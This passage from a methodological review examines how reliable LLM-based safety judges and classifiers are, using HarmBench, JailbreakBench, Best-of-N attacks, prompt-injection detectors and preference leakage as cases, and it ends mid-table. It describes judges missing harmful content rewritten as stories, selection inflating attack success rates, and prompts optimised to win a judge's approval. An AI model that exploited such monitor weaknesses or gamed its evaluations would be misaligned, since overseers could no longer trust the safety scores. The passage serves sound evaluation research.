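The comparison depends almost entirely on the 18 texts where the judges disagree, so the delta method is only a rough guide here. Pairing also requires both judges' labels for each text, which is a good reason to publish them. If the two judges' F1 scores come from different papers, readers usually have to use the wider interval.

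A small sample can easily miss a substantial difference in F1. In simulations by Hsu and colleagues, a test comparing classifiers with F1 scores of 0.615 and 0.720 detected the difference 86.5% of the time with 250 cases, 100 of them positive, but only 46.5% of the time with 100 cases, 40 of them positive. They assumed that the two classifiers' predictions are unrelated, and they acknowledge that related predictions can make the intervals inaccurate and reduce the test's power. Judges often make the same mistakes, as the two HarmBench classifiers did, so a paired test should usually detect a difference of this size more often than these figures suggest.

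Averaging repeated runs can reduce the uncertainty further when labels or answers vary from run to run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4% for a paired comparison of two models on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, and 1% to 2% with averaging. *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining* (2025) provides joint intervals for comparing three or more judges, which are wider because they must hold for all the judges at once.

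### Choosing the best of several judges

A confidence interval is valid if the researcher chose the judge before seeing its score. The highest score among several judges, prompts or thresholds tends to be partly due to luck, as with the 20 prompts in the earlier example. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse.

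Suppose 20 candidates all have a true F1 of 0.80 and their scores are unrelated. The best score will be about 1.87 standard errors above the average, which is about 0.86 when the standard error is 0.031. If the scores are correlated, the excess over 0.80 is multiplied by √(1 − correlation). For related candidates, the table uses a correlation of 0.72, the same as between the scores of judges A and B above.

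| Candidates tried | 100 positives, unrelated | 100 positives, related | 30 positives, unrelated | 30 positives, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

These are approximate averages. Neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same labels, so tuning a threshold usually inflates the score less than choosing among different models. The inflation is also smaller if one candidate is much better than the rest, because it would score highest on most samples.

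An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for selecting the highest-scoring candidate. With 20 unrelated candidates and 100 positives, the winner's F1 of 0.86 would have an interval of about 0.81 to 0.91, which excludes the true value of 0.80. For HarmBench's classifier, the formula gives 0.87 to 0.92 around Gao's F1 of 0.899, but this range doesn't account for any inflation from tuning the judge on the same labels.

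*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect in programs that repeatedly rewrite an instruction and keep the versions that score better. After 19 rounds, the gain measured on the texts used for selection was too high by an average of 10.8 percentage points with the smallest selection sets and 1.8 points with the largest. Testing the original and final instructions on fresh texts removed the bias. When a loop selected on 16 texts and its gain was then measured on 64 fresh ones, the result was more accurate than when a loop selected on 64 texts and its gain was measured on those same texts.

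The annotation guide suggests using 10% to 20% of the labels to write and revise prompts, 40% to 60% to choose among the candidates, and 20% to 30% to score the winner. With 300 texts, even 30% leaves only 90 for the final score. If a third of those are positive, there are about 30 positives, and the interval around an F1 of 0.80 would again be about 0.69 to 0.91.

The typical error of that final score, 0.057, is about as large as the inflation from choosing among 20 unrelated candidates on all 300 texts, and larger than the inflation from choosing among 20 related ones. A researcher with so few labels can therefore reasonably use all of them to choose a judge, but should label a fresh sample before reporting the judge's F1. If there is no money for more labels, the held-out score is still better to publish, because its interval shows how uncertain it is. Readers can't easily estimate the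 inflation, because it depends on how many versions the researcher tried and how similar they were, which papers rarely report.

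## Does the score hold for the texts the judge will later grade?

A confidence interval for F1 accounts for the chance variation in drawing validation texts from one pool. Researchers usually then run the judge on texts from outside that pool, such as answers from a newer model or answers to different requests. A difference between the validation texts and the texts graded later is a distribution shift.

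Sometimes only the true rate changes. Suppose a new model gives harmful answers half as often as the old one, but its answers in each category, harmful and harmless, resemble the old model's. The judge's recall and specificity then stay the same. In the running example, the true rate falls from 33% to 17% and F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Researchers can calculate these changes without new labels.

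A judge's recall and specificity usually change when it grades texts unlike those it was validated on, and no formula predicts by how much. A judge that learned to recognise harmful answers written as numbered steps may miss the same content in a dialogue. Researchers can measure the change only by having people label some of the new texts.

### One classifier on two benchmarks

HarmBench's classifier did well on HarmBench's own texts, which its developers had used for tuning. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a separate benchmark, tested it and five other judges on 300 texts. Of these, 200 were responses to attempts to get harmful answers. Three experts labelled them and agreed with each other about 95% of the time. The other 100 were harmless examples from XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

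HarmBench's classifier matched the labels on 78.3% of the 300 texts. It flagged 26.8% of the harmless texts and missed 12.7% of the harmful ones. The table compares these results with Gao's measurement on HarmBench's texts. The middle column shows what the results would have been if only the true rate had changed.

| | HarmBench's texts | JailbreakBench's true rate, old error rates | JailbreakBench's texts, as measured |
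|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 45% | 37% | 37% |
| Recall | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

F1 fell by 0.15, and the lower true rate explains only about 0.03 of that. The rest comes from higher error rates on the new texts.

The false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless texts the researchers included. *JailbreakBench* reports that many of the classifier's false positives were on examples from XSTest. If the classifier's rate on the other 90 harmless texts was 16%, as it was on HarmBench's texts, then about 14 of its 51 false positives were on those texts and 37 were on the 100 from XSTest. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so its classifier mainly has to decide whether a response does what the request asked. A helpful answer to a harmless question can easily meet that criterion, which probably explains many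 of these errors. A researcher who sends only harmful requests should therefore expect a false positive rate below 27%.

The judges' ranking also changed. HarmBench's classifier scored higher than GPT-4 on HarmBench's texts (93.2% to 88.4%), but GPT-4 scored much higher on JailbreakBench's (90.3% to 78.3%). Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model with a custom prompt, did best there, at 90.7%. *JailbreakBench* chose Llama-3-70B because GPT-4 is expensive and OpenAI can change it.

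*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) later tested HarmBench's classifier on a random subset of the same texts, 50 harmful and 50 harmless. Its F1 was 0.84, up from 0.75, although the classifier and the kind of text were the same. The change in class balance alone would raise F1 to 0.82, and the remaining 0.02 is well within sampling error.

### Changing only the style

Eiras and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each of the 100 responses as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story. People who could not see the original labels labeled the rewritten texts again, and their labels matched the originals on 99% to 100% of the texts. The true rate therefore stayed at 50%, and any change in the judges' results came from the style.

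The story style had the largest effect. The table shows results for four open safety classifiers. The reported rates were calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | False negative rate, original → story | False positive rate, original → story | F1, original → story | Reported rate, original → story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.14 | 0.84 → 0.72 | 55% → 39% |
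| ShieldGemma | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.45 | 30% → 17% |
| WildGuard | 0.02 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.06 | 0.93 → 0.91 | 55% → 47% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 0.04 → 0.02 | 0.12 → 0.18 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 54% → 58% |

With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, a model that switched to telling stories would appear 16 points safer without giving fewer harmful answers. WildGuard's F1 hardly changed, but the rate of harmful answers it reported fell by eight points because it flagged fewer of both the harmful and the harmless texts. The bulleted style had little effect and slightly improved accuracy for all four judges.

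The samples are small, and the increase of 0.24 in HarmBench's false negative rate amounts to 12 of 50 harmful texts. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, because the classifier labelled the same 50 answers in both styles, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If no text changed in the opposite direction, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.36. The rewriting was deliberate and uniform, so the experiment shows how sensitive the judges are to style but not how often real models differ this much in style.

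More recent tests support this. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) built *Judge Reliability Harness*, a program that edits texts and checks whether a judge's scores change when they should. They tested four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable in every setting. Changes in formatting, wording or length were enough to cause errors.

A judge's agreement with people can also depend on which model wrote the text. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests spread over several turns of conversation, people checked two judges on responses from five models. One judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had especially low agreement with people on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3. The attack success rates from two further judges differed by about 30% for the same two models.

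### Are safety judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, that judges do only slightly better than chance in tests of attacks on language models. Schwinn and colleagues randomly sampled 100 requests from HarmBench's test set and collected responses from Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. They used direct requests and four attack methods (GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR).

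People labelled 6,642 of the responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or higher as harmful. As in HarmBench, a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid a labelling company to label the other 4,272. The company's annotators first had to pass a quiz with ten examples. The researchers reviewed 90 of the company's labels and agreed with 95% of them.

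They then compared four judges (HarmBench's classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) with the human labels on 2,746 responses. Half the responses for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text, or 53% according to a caption. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1's responses to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

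A different threshold would not have helped much. The area under the ROC curve measures performance across all thresholds. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for scores that separate the classes perfectly. On Llama 3.1's responses, JailJudge's area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

Errors in the human labels cannot explain such low accuracy. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would still be right on about 90% of the balanced set. But chance may explain some of the variation between models and attacks. The 20 combinations average about 137 responses each, so each accuracy has a standard error of about four points, or more if responses to the same request tend to be misjudged together.

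#### Which responses people labelled

The larger problem is that people labelled only responses that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues explain that most attempts fail, so labelling unflagged responses would have used up their budget on obvious refusals.

The sample contains only responses that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful, which leaves out nearly all the easy negatives. StrongREJECT misjudged every harmless response in the sample, and other judges are likely to find many of these difficult too. The judges' specificity is therefore probably much lower on the sample than on all responses. Their measured recall could be too high, because the sample contains none of the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed.

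The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 of 6,642 is 22%. The paper calls the two classes relatively balanced, but there are more than three times as many harmless responses as harmful ones. StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about 78% of the labelled responses. To make the balanced set, the team must have kept nearly all the harmful responses and about a quarter of the harmless ones.

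To see how much this selection matters, suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and 220 of the flagged ones are harmful. A second judge has a recall and a specificity of only 0.55 on these 1,000. The other 9,000 responses are all harmless refusals, and the second judge flags 1% of them.

| Second judge | Flagged responses, balanced | All 1,000 flagged responses | All 10,000 responses |
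|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 22% | 2.2% |
| Recall | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Specificity | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Youden's J | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Reported rate | 50% | 47% | 5.6% |

The second judge does much better than chance across all 10,000 responses. "Near chance" describes its performance on the contested responses that remain after the easy ones are removed. But its precision on the full set is still only 0.22, and the rate it reports is about two and a half times the true rate. The headline is too broad, but the practical warning about inflated success rates may well be right.

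HarmBench's classifier did much better on another balanced sample. Its accuracy was 83% on the 100 original responses that Eiras and colleagues used, half of which were harmful.

#### The corrected success rates

Schwinn and colleagues also multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision to estimate how much the judge's errors inflate published results. In their main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it, partly because it selects outputs by a judge's score.

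Multiplying the share of flagged responses by the judge's precision removes false positives but does not add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. The number missed cannot be estimated from the study's data, because nobody labelled any unflagged responses. If the judge's recall on single responses was 0.80, the corrected rate of harmful responses would be a fifth too low.

A second difficulty is that an attack usually counts as successful on a request if the judge flags any of the responses to it. With a precision of 22%, one flagged response has a 22% chance of being harmful, but five unrelated ones have a 71% chance of including at least one that is harmful. Multiplying by precision therefore overcorrects for requests with several flagged responses. Responses to the same request are usually related, so the real chance is probably between these two figures. Schwinn and colleagues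 recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. When three judges all mislabelled a response, the remaining judge was right in as few as 17% of cases. Agreement among judges is therefore a poor substitute for human labels when the texts change.

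Some requests were easier to judge than others. Keeping only the 41 that the judges graded most accurately raised their average accuracy to 70%, and the team released these requests as a benchmark called ReliableBench. The benchmark should make comparisons between attacks less noisy, but a success rate on those 41 requests may not apply to the ones left out.

### Error rates that cannot hold

In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the judges misclassified 16.4% of hazardous responses and 37.9% of safe ones, which gives a Youden's J of 0.46. MLCommons had tuned the combination of judges to miss few hazardous responses, even though this meant more false alarms.

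With these error rates, the reported unsafe rate would be 37.9% for a model that never gave a hazardous response, and higher for any other model. But the benchmark's average unsafe rates are 11.08% for ordinary prompts and 18.65% for prompts altered by an attack. If the judges still flagged 83.6% of the hazardous responses, their false positive rate was at most about 11% on ordinary prompts and 19% on altered prompts.

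The validation texts were probably harder to judge than the benchmark texts. People labelled 12 models' responses to 10 attacks on 15 prompts, whereas the benchmark graded eight models on 264 prompts, with and without attacks. Several of the eight are large recent models, which may refuse more often and more plainly. The validation texts also included no examples of two attacks that MLCommons added later.

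Other researchers can make the same check without labelling any texts. If a judge is better than guessing, its reported rate must lie between its false positive rate and its recall. For the judge in the running example, the reported rate should be between 10% and 80% on any set of texts. If the rate is 6% on a large new set, the judge's error rates must have changed. A rate inside the range doesn't show that the error rates have stayed the same, because many combinations of errors could produce it.

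The change in error rates also makes it harder to interpret the benchmark's main result, the increase of 7.57 points under attack. MLCommons says responses to attacks are harder to judge than responses to ordinary prompts. Suppose the attacks had no effect, so that 8% of responses were hazardous in both conditions, and recall stayed at 83.6%. A false positive rate of 4.8% on ordinary prompts and 13.0% under attack would then produce the reported figures. This is an extreme case, and the attacks probably had some effect, but the published error rates cannot rule out this possibility.

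MLCommons warns against treating the unsafe rates as precise and relies more on relative grades, which it expects to offset part of the shared error. It also found that the human labels varied more with the model that produced the response than with the annotator, so it plans to label responses from more models for the next version. It also plans to have more responses adjudicated, since a single person labelled all but 40 of the 859 in the current set.

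### A classifier that mostly carried over

The results for the classifier of narrative space are more encouraging. Rohrbacher and colleagues fine-tuned it on human fiction, where its macro-F1 was 0.82 in English and 0.85 in German. On 600 machine-written sentences, its macro-F1 was 0.785. Its kappa with the final human labels was 0.725, almost as high as the 0.736 between the two annotators.

Of the 132 sentences the classifier got wrong, 79 belonged to "no space", the category for sentences without a spatial setting. Recall for that category was 0.59, compared with 0.90 on English human fiction and 0.93 on German.

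Much of this drop may come from the sampling. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier put exactly 120 of the 600 sentences in each of its five categories, so the researchers evidently sampled by its labels. If it labels more than a fifth of all sentences "no space", the sample underrepresents the "no space" sentences it labeled correctly. If it gives that label to half the sentences in the stories and divides the rest equally among the other four categories, weighting the sample accordingly raises recall for "no space" from 0.59 to 0.85.

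Precision does not need this correction. With equal numbers in each category, accuracy on the sample equals average precision, so it is comparable to the average precision on human fiction in the table.

| Source of the sentences | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Human fiction | 81% | 84% |
| GPT 4.1 | 81.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 77.3% | 85.3% |
| LlaMA 3.3 | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| Mistral 3.2 | 72.0% | 62.7% |

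Each figure for a model comes from 75 sentences and has a standard error of about five points, so only the German result for Mistral 3.2 is clearly worse than the result on human fiction. Mistral 3.2 sometimes wrote ungrammatical or incoherent sentences, which the annotators marked as "no space". The classifier was trained only on well-formed prose and tended to assign these sentences a spatial category.

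The study's main finding, that machine-written stories dwell on atmosphere, depends on the category "perceived space". The classifier confused it with "action space", the category for characters moving and handling things, in only six of the 600 sentences. Across all four models, 70.8% of the sentences it labelled as perceived space were correct. It gave this label to 47% of GPT 4.1's English opening sentences. If 70.8% of those labels were also correct, 33% of the openings would be correctly labelled perceived space, far above the classifier's figure of 19% for human fiction. The precision for GPT 4.1 is probably higher, because Mistral 3.2 wrote over half the "no space" sentences that the classifier mistook for perceived space.

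### What a recheck must contain

A recheck needs human labels on a sample of the texts the judge will grade. If the researcher plans to compare several models or prompting methods, the sample must include enough texts from each. Someone who looked only at the overall accuracy of 78.0% would have missed the problem with Mistral 3.2's German stories.

The sample must also include texts the judge did not flag, because a sample of flagged texts alone gives no estimate of how many the judge missed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a check of 500 responses from a small model, sampled by the verdicts of two judges and then reweighted to represent about 4 million. One judge had a precision of 14% and the other, HarmBench's classifier, 79%. People also found 3 harmful responses among 96 that both judges had passed. The judges passed most of the 4 million, so a 3% rate would amount to roughly 100,000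 harmful responses, though with only three cases the true number could be several times larger or smaller.

Researchers should compare recall and specificity with their original values, because F1 changes whenever the share of texts that are truly positive does. This comparison takes more labels than most projects plan for. With 100 positives in both the old and the new sample, a test would detect a drop in recall from 0.80 to 0.65 only about two thirds of the time. A recheck with 20 or 30 positives can reveal a collapse like the one Eiras and colleagues found for stories, but it can't show that recall has stayed the same.

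The annotators should follow the original written rules and work without seeing the judge's labels. Some of the old validation texts should be mixed in with the new ones. If the annotators label the old texts differently than the original annotators did, part of any apparent change in the judge's accuracy may come from a change in how people label.

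## What goes wrong when the classifier was trained on similar data?

Unfamiliar texts can make a judge worse than its validation score suggests, but texts can also be too familiar. If the judge shares data or ancestry with the validation sample or the generator, it can score well without recognising the property that the researcher wants to count. This can happen in four ways:

- The validation sample resembles the classifier's training data, so the classifier can do well by recognising familiar wording.
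- The generator learned from the same data as the classifier, so both have the same gaps and habits.
- Someone used the judge or a close relative of it to select or optimise the outputs, which concentrates its mistakes among them.
- The classifier learned from another model's labels and repeats that model's mistakes.

### Familiar validation texts

The most direct tests involve classifiers that screen prompts sent to a language model. These classifiers label requests instead of generated answers, but researchers validate them in the same way. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) fine-tuned a classifier to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an application's instructions to its model. Akhi wrote 5,441 synthetic prompts, most of them built from 12 task templates and 48 short documents, and tested the same classifier set-up in two ways.

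| Test prompts | Accuracy | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of the training pool | 100.0% | 100.0% | 64% |
| New documents and wording, three attack types left out of training | 75.5% | 77.9% | 79.5% |

In the random test, 70.1% of the prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt, and every type of attack had also appeared in training. The score of 100% is a fair prediction of the classifier's performance on more prompts from these templates, but not on anything else.

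The second F1 is lower than a rule that flags every prompt would get, but two thirds of these test prompts are malicious, which favours such a rule. The classifier's accuracy and F1 imply a recall of about 0.65 and a false positive rate of about 5%. Its Youden's J (recall minus false positive rate) is therefore about 0.60, compared with 0 for the rule.

The low recall comes mainly from the attack types omitted from the training data. The classifier found 18.2% of the attacks of one omitted type, but every attack in two categories it had seen in training. The omitted types were not especially hard to detect, since ProtectAI v2, a published classifier, labelled 93.6% of the same test prompts correctly. Adding 24 examples of omitted types to the training data raised the new classifier's score on part of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%.

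In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) left out whole datasets instead. The classifiers used a language model's internal activations to separate malicious from harmless prompts, which came from 18 public datasets. For the main model, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin trained on all but one dataset and tested on the remaining one. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The area was 0.997 on the datasets' official test splits, so using those splits did not correct the overestimate.

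A classifier can score well on such a collection by learning where each prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the source is enough to label their prompts correctly. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on datasets that contain both classes, and removing 14 features that seemed to depend on the source changed the area by only 0.1 points.

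Published safety classifiers can also do much worse on new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them. The one with the highest overall accuracy scored 91.0% on public prompts but 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. The new prompts were also subtler, so the drop does not prove that its developers had trained it on the public ones.

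### A generator and a judge with the same training data

Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, compared programs that rewrite a sentence in a different style, for example turning a negative review into a positive one. For each of three datasets, they trained a style classifier on the data they had used for the programs, then measured the share of rewritten sentences that the classifier assigned to the target style. Crowdworkers also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the sentences matched that style.

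Across seven programs, the rank correlation between the classifier's scores and the human ratings was 0.99 on Yelp reviews and 0.98 on image captions, but −0.04 on Amazon reviews. The table shows four of the programs.

| Program | Yelp: classifier | Yelp: people | Amazon: classifier | Amazon: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossAligned | 73.7% | 3.5 | 74.1% | 2.9 |
| RetrieveOnly | 95.4% | 4.2 | 70.3% | 3.1 |
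| DeleteOnly | 85.7% | 3.9 | 45.6% | 3.2 |
| DeleteAndRetrieve | 88.7% | 4.0 | 48.0% | 3.4 |

On Amazon, people rated DeleteAndRetrieve highest of the seven programs, while the classifier ranked it fifth. Li, Jia and colleagues found that reviews of some kinds of product are nearly all positive or nearly all negative. The classifier had evidently learned to use the product as a clue to the sentiment, and this clue was wrong when a program wrote a negative review of a usually popular product. CrossAligned may have benefited from often producing common sentences that had little to do with the original, since these would look typical to a classifier trained on the same reviews.

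Shared data alone can't explain the failure, because the classifiers for Yelp and the captions also shared data with the programs. A classifier trained on a different set of Amazon reviews would probably have learned the same clue. The human ratings on Amazon also covered a narrower range (2.8 to 3.4, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 on Yelp), which makes a correlation harder to detect with only seven programs.

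Developers now often train language models on text written by other language models, and may then use one of those models as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether such a judge favours its "students", the models trained on its text. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared pairs of answers from different students and chose the better one.

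The preference leakage score compares each judge's win rate for its own student with the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If one judge gives its student a win rate of 62% and the other gives the same student 38%, the average is 50%, so the first judge's figure is 24% above it. The score averages this excess over both students.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for LLaMA and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and LLaMA. A score of zero does not show that two judges are unbiased, because both may favour the same student. For the pair with the highest score, Li, Sun and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

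| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small BERT classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Style therefore passes from teacher to student, and it seems to affect the judges' choices. Rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0% in a related test.

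These scores measure disagreement between judges, so they cannot show which judge is wrong. A further test used human preferences as the reference. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its students' answers 17.8 points more often than it wrongly preferred their opponents'. Changing the judge's instructions did not help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3 points. A judge that labels texts one at a time could likewise have different error rates for related and unrelated systems.

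### Outputs that the judge helped to select

A validation sample of ordinary outputs measures how often the judge mislabels such outputs. If a researcher generates many outputs and keeps one that the judge flags, the judge is much more likely to be wrong about that output than about one in the validation sample.

Suppose a judge has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 0.80. Its F1 on a sample with equal numbers of positives and negatives would be 0.88. A researcher then generates 100 responses to each request and counts the request as a success if the judge flags any of them. If all 100 responses are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

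1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

The attack success rate would then be 63% for a model that had given no harmful answers. It would be about 10% with 10 responses per request, and about 95% with 300.

Errors on responses to the same request are usually correlated, which lowers these figures. If all the false alarms came from a tenth of the requests, and the judge wrongly flagged 10% of the responses to those requests, the success rate with 100 responses per request would be about 10%, still ten times the 1% false positive rate in the validation sample. This kind of selection probably inflated the Best-of-N results in Schwinn and colleagues' study.

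The same arithmetic applies when a judge gives scores instead of yes-or-no labels. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied systems that generate N answers and return the one with the highest learned score. The returned answer comes from the top 1% of all scores with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 47% for N = 64 and 63% for N = 100. Its expected true quality is

∫ Q(u) × N × uᴺ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1,

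where Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at score rank u, and u = 1 is the highest rank. As N grows, the result depends more and more on the very top of the ranking, which has little effect on an average such as accuracy or F1.

True quality may therefore start to fall while the learned score is still rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking this way for methods that select among finished outputs. Whether it happens depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. If the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, generating more answers keeps raising the expected quality of the selected one. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores mostly reflect errors, and the quality of the selected answers eventually falls back to the average.

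Gui and colleagues found that this was rare in practice. They tested 13 learned scoring models on five tasks with verifiable answers, using 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. In the worst case, choosing the top-scoring program out of 32 instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. The models' overall ranking accuracy predicted these failures almost as well as a measure based only on the top scores, so a conventional validation score was still informative. But a search over more than 32 answers could expose errors that this test missed.

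Developers can also optimise the prompt that produces the outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that reported defects and explained its reasoning. Revising the prompt raised an automatic judge's pass rate for the explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the precision of the defect reports did not change.

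Selecting outputs that a classifier labels harmless is a milder version of the same problem. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reduced a language model's toxicity by filtering its training data, steering its word choices and rejecting toxic outputs. They measured the results with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They used a separate BERT model to reject outputs so that the same classifier wouldn't both filter and grade them, but they still filtered the training data with Perspective.

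For non-toxic prompts, the chance that Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic fell from 44% to about 1% under the strongest combinations. Human raters confirmed that toxicity had fallen. But after strong filtering, most of the texts that Perspective still rated as likely toxic were false positives. Many mentioned identity groups. For one filtered model, 30.2% of the texts that Perspective rated as toxic contained the word "gay".

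Precision falls as positives become rarer, so the share of flagged texts that were false positives would have risen even if the classifier's error rates had stayed the same. The result is still a reason not to optimise further, because lowering the score again might mostly remove harmless texts about gay people. Welbl and colleagues found that training on filtered data had already made their model worse at predicting text about some minority groups.

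### HarmBench's development classifier

Mazeika and colleagues pointed out that several earlier studies had used the same classifier both to search for harmful outputs and to report the success rate. They forbade this for HarmBench and provided a second classifier that developers can use instead. It is a version of Mistral 7B trained on half of the main classifier's training examples.

The two classifiers share 26 errors on the human-labelled responses, far more than expected by chance. Mazeika and colleagues still concluded that the two are "distinct enough" for developers to use one and keep the other as a valid test.

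The development classifier was wrong on 63% (26 of 41) of the cases the main classifier got wrong, but on only about 4% of the cases the main classifier got right.

The main classifier also makes 26 of the development classifier's 51 errors (51%), and this share is the important figure for somebody selecting outputs. In the example with 100 harmless responses per request, if a developer used the development classifier to pick a flagged response and the main classifier then graded it, the false success rate would be about 32% (0.63 × 0.51). That is about half the rate with one classifier in both roles. If the main classifier had a false positive rate of 1% and made its errors independently, the false success rate would be only 0.6%.

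This is a rough estimate, because the 51 errors include missed harmful responses as well as false alarms, and only false alarms matter here. It also assumes the overlap is the same on selected responses as on ordinary ones. Still, the figures support a weaker conclusion than the paper's. The second classifier removes part of the bias, but the count of shared errors suggests that much of it remains.

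The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports 88.6% agreement with people for the development classifier, which would mean about 68 errors on 600 responses, but 51 errors would mean 91.5% agreement. If 68 is correct, only 38% of the development classifier's errors carry over, which lowers the false success rate in the example to 24%.

### Mistakes copied from a teacher

HarmBench's two classifiers learned from GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 consistently mislabels some kind of response, both can learn to do the same. The training method may encourage this, because it added responses on which GPT-4 and the current classifier disagreed, with GPT-4's labels. Whenever the classifier was right and GPT-4 was wrong, the classifier was then trained on the wrong label.

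Suppose a teacher mislabels 48 of 600 texts (8%), and two students each reproduce 97% of its labels, departing from the rest at random. Each student then labels 89.5% of the texts correctly and makes about 63 errors. The students share about 46 errors, compared with about 7 if their errors were independent. The 97% measures how well each student copied the teacher, and would be just as high if the teacher were wrong more often. The students also agree with each other on 94% of the texts, which is equally poor evidence that either is right.

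A teacher's random mistakes do less damage than its systematic ones, because they have no pattern for a student to learn. Developers can reduce the systematic mistakes by checking the teacher's judgments against people's, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they tuned GPT-4's prompts.

The 26 shared errors fit this explanation but do not prove it, since people may have mislabelled some of these responses and others may be hard for any classifier. *Preference Leakage* offers indirect support from its inheritance test, which trained one model on a judge's answers and a second model on the first model's answers. The judge still favoured the second model. This shows that a teacher's style can survive two rounds of training, and labelling errors may too.

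### When is shared data harmless?

A classifier needs training data that resembles the texts it will grade. If a researcher trains a classifier on a random part of a collection in order to label the rest, another random part is the right validation sample. A test on unfamiliar sources would underestimate how well the classifier labels the rest of the collection.

A classifier can also learn patterns that carry over to new sources. On one of Fomin's datasets, safeguard, accuracy was 97.9% when the training data included the dataset and 96.7% when it did not. On another, jayavibhav, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an experiment that left selected risk topics out of the training data. Accuracy dropped notably only for copyright violations, to 62.2%. But all the prompts came from one dataset, so the classifier may still have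 benefited from familiar wording.

Whether an error matters can also depend on how the judge is used. Wahi notes that adding the same amount to every score does no harm when a system picks the highest-scoring output, because the ranking stays the same. It would still distort a reported rate, since more texts would pass a fixed threshold.

A researcher can test for each kind of dependence separately.

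| Possible problem | Test | Result if the sharing is harmless |
|---|---|---|
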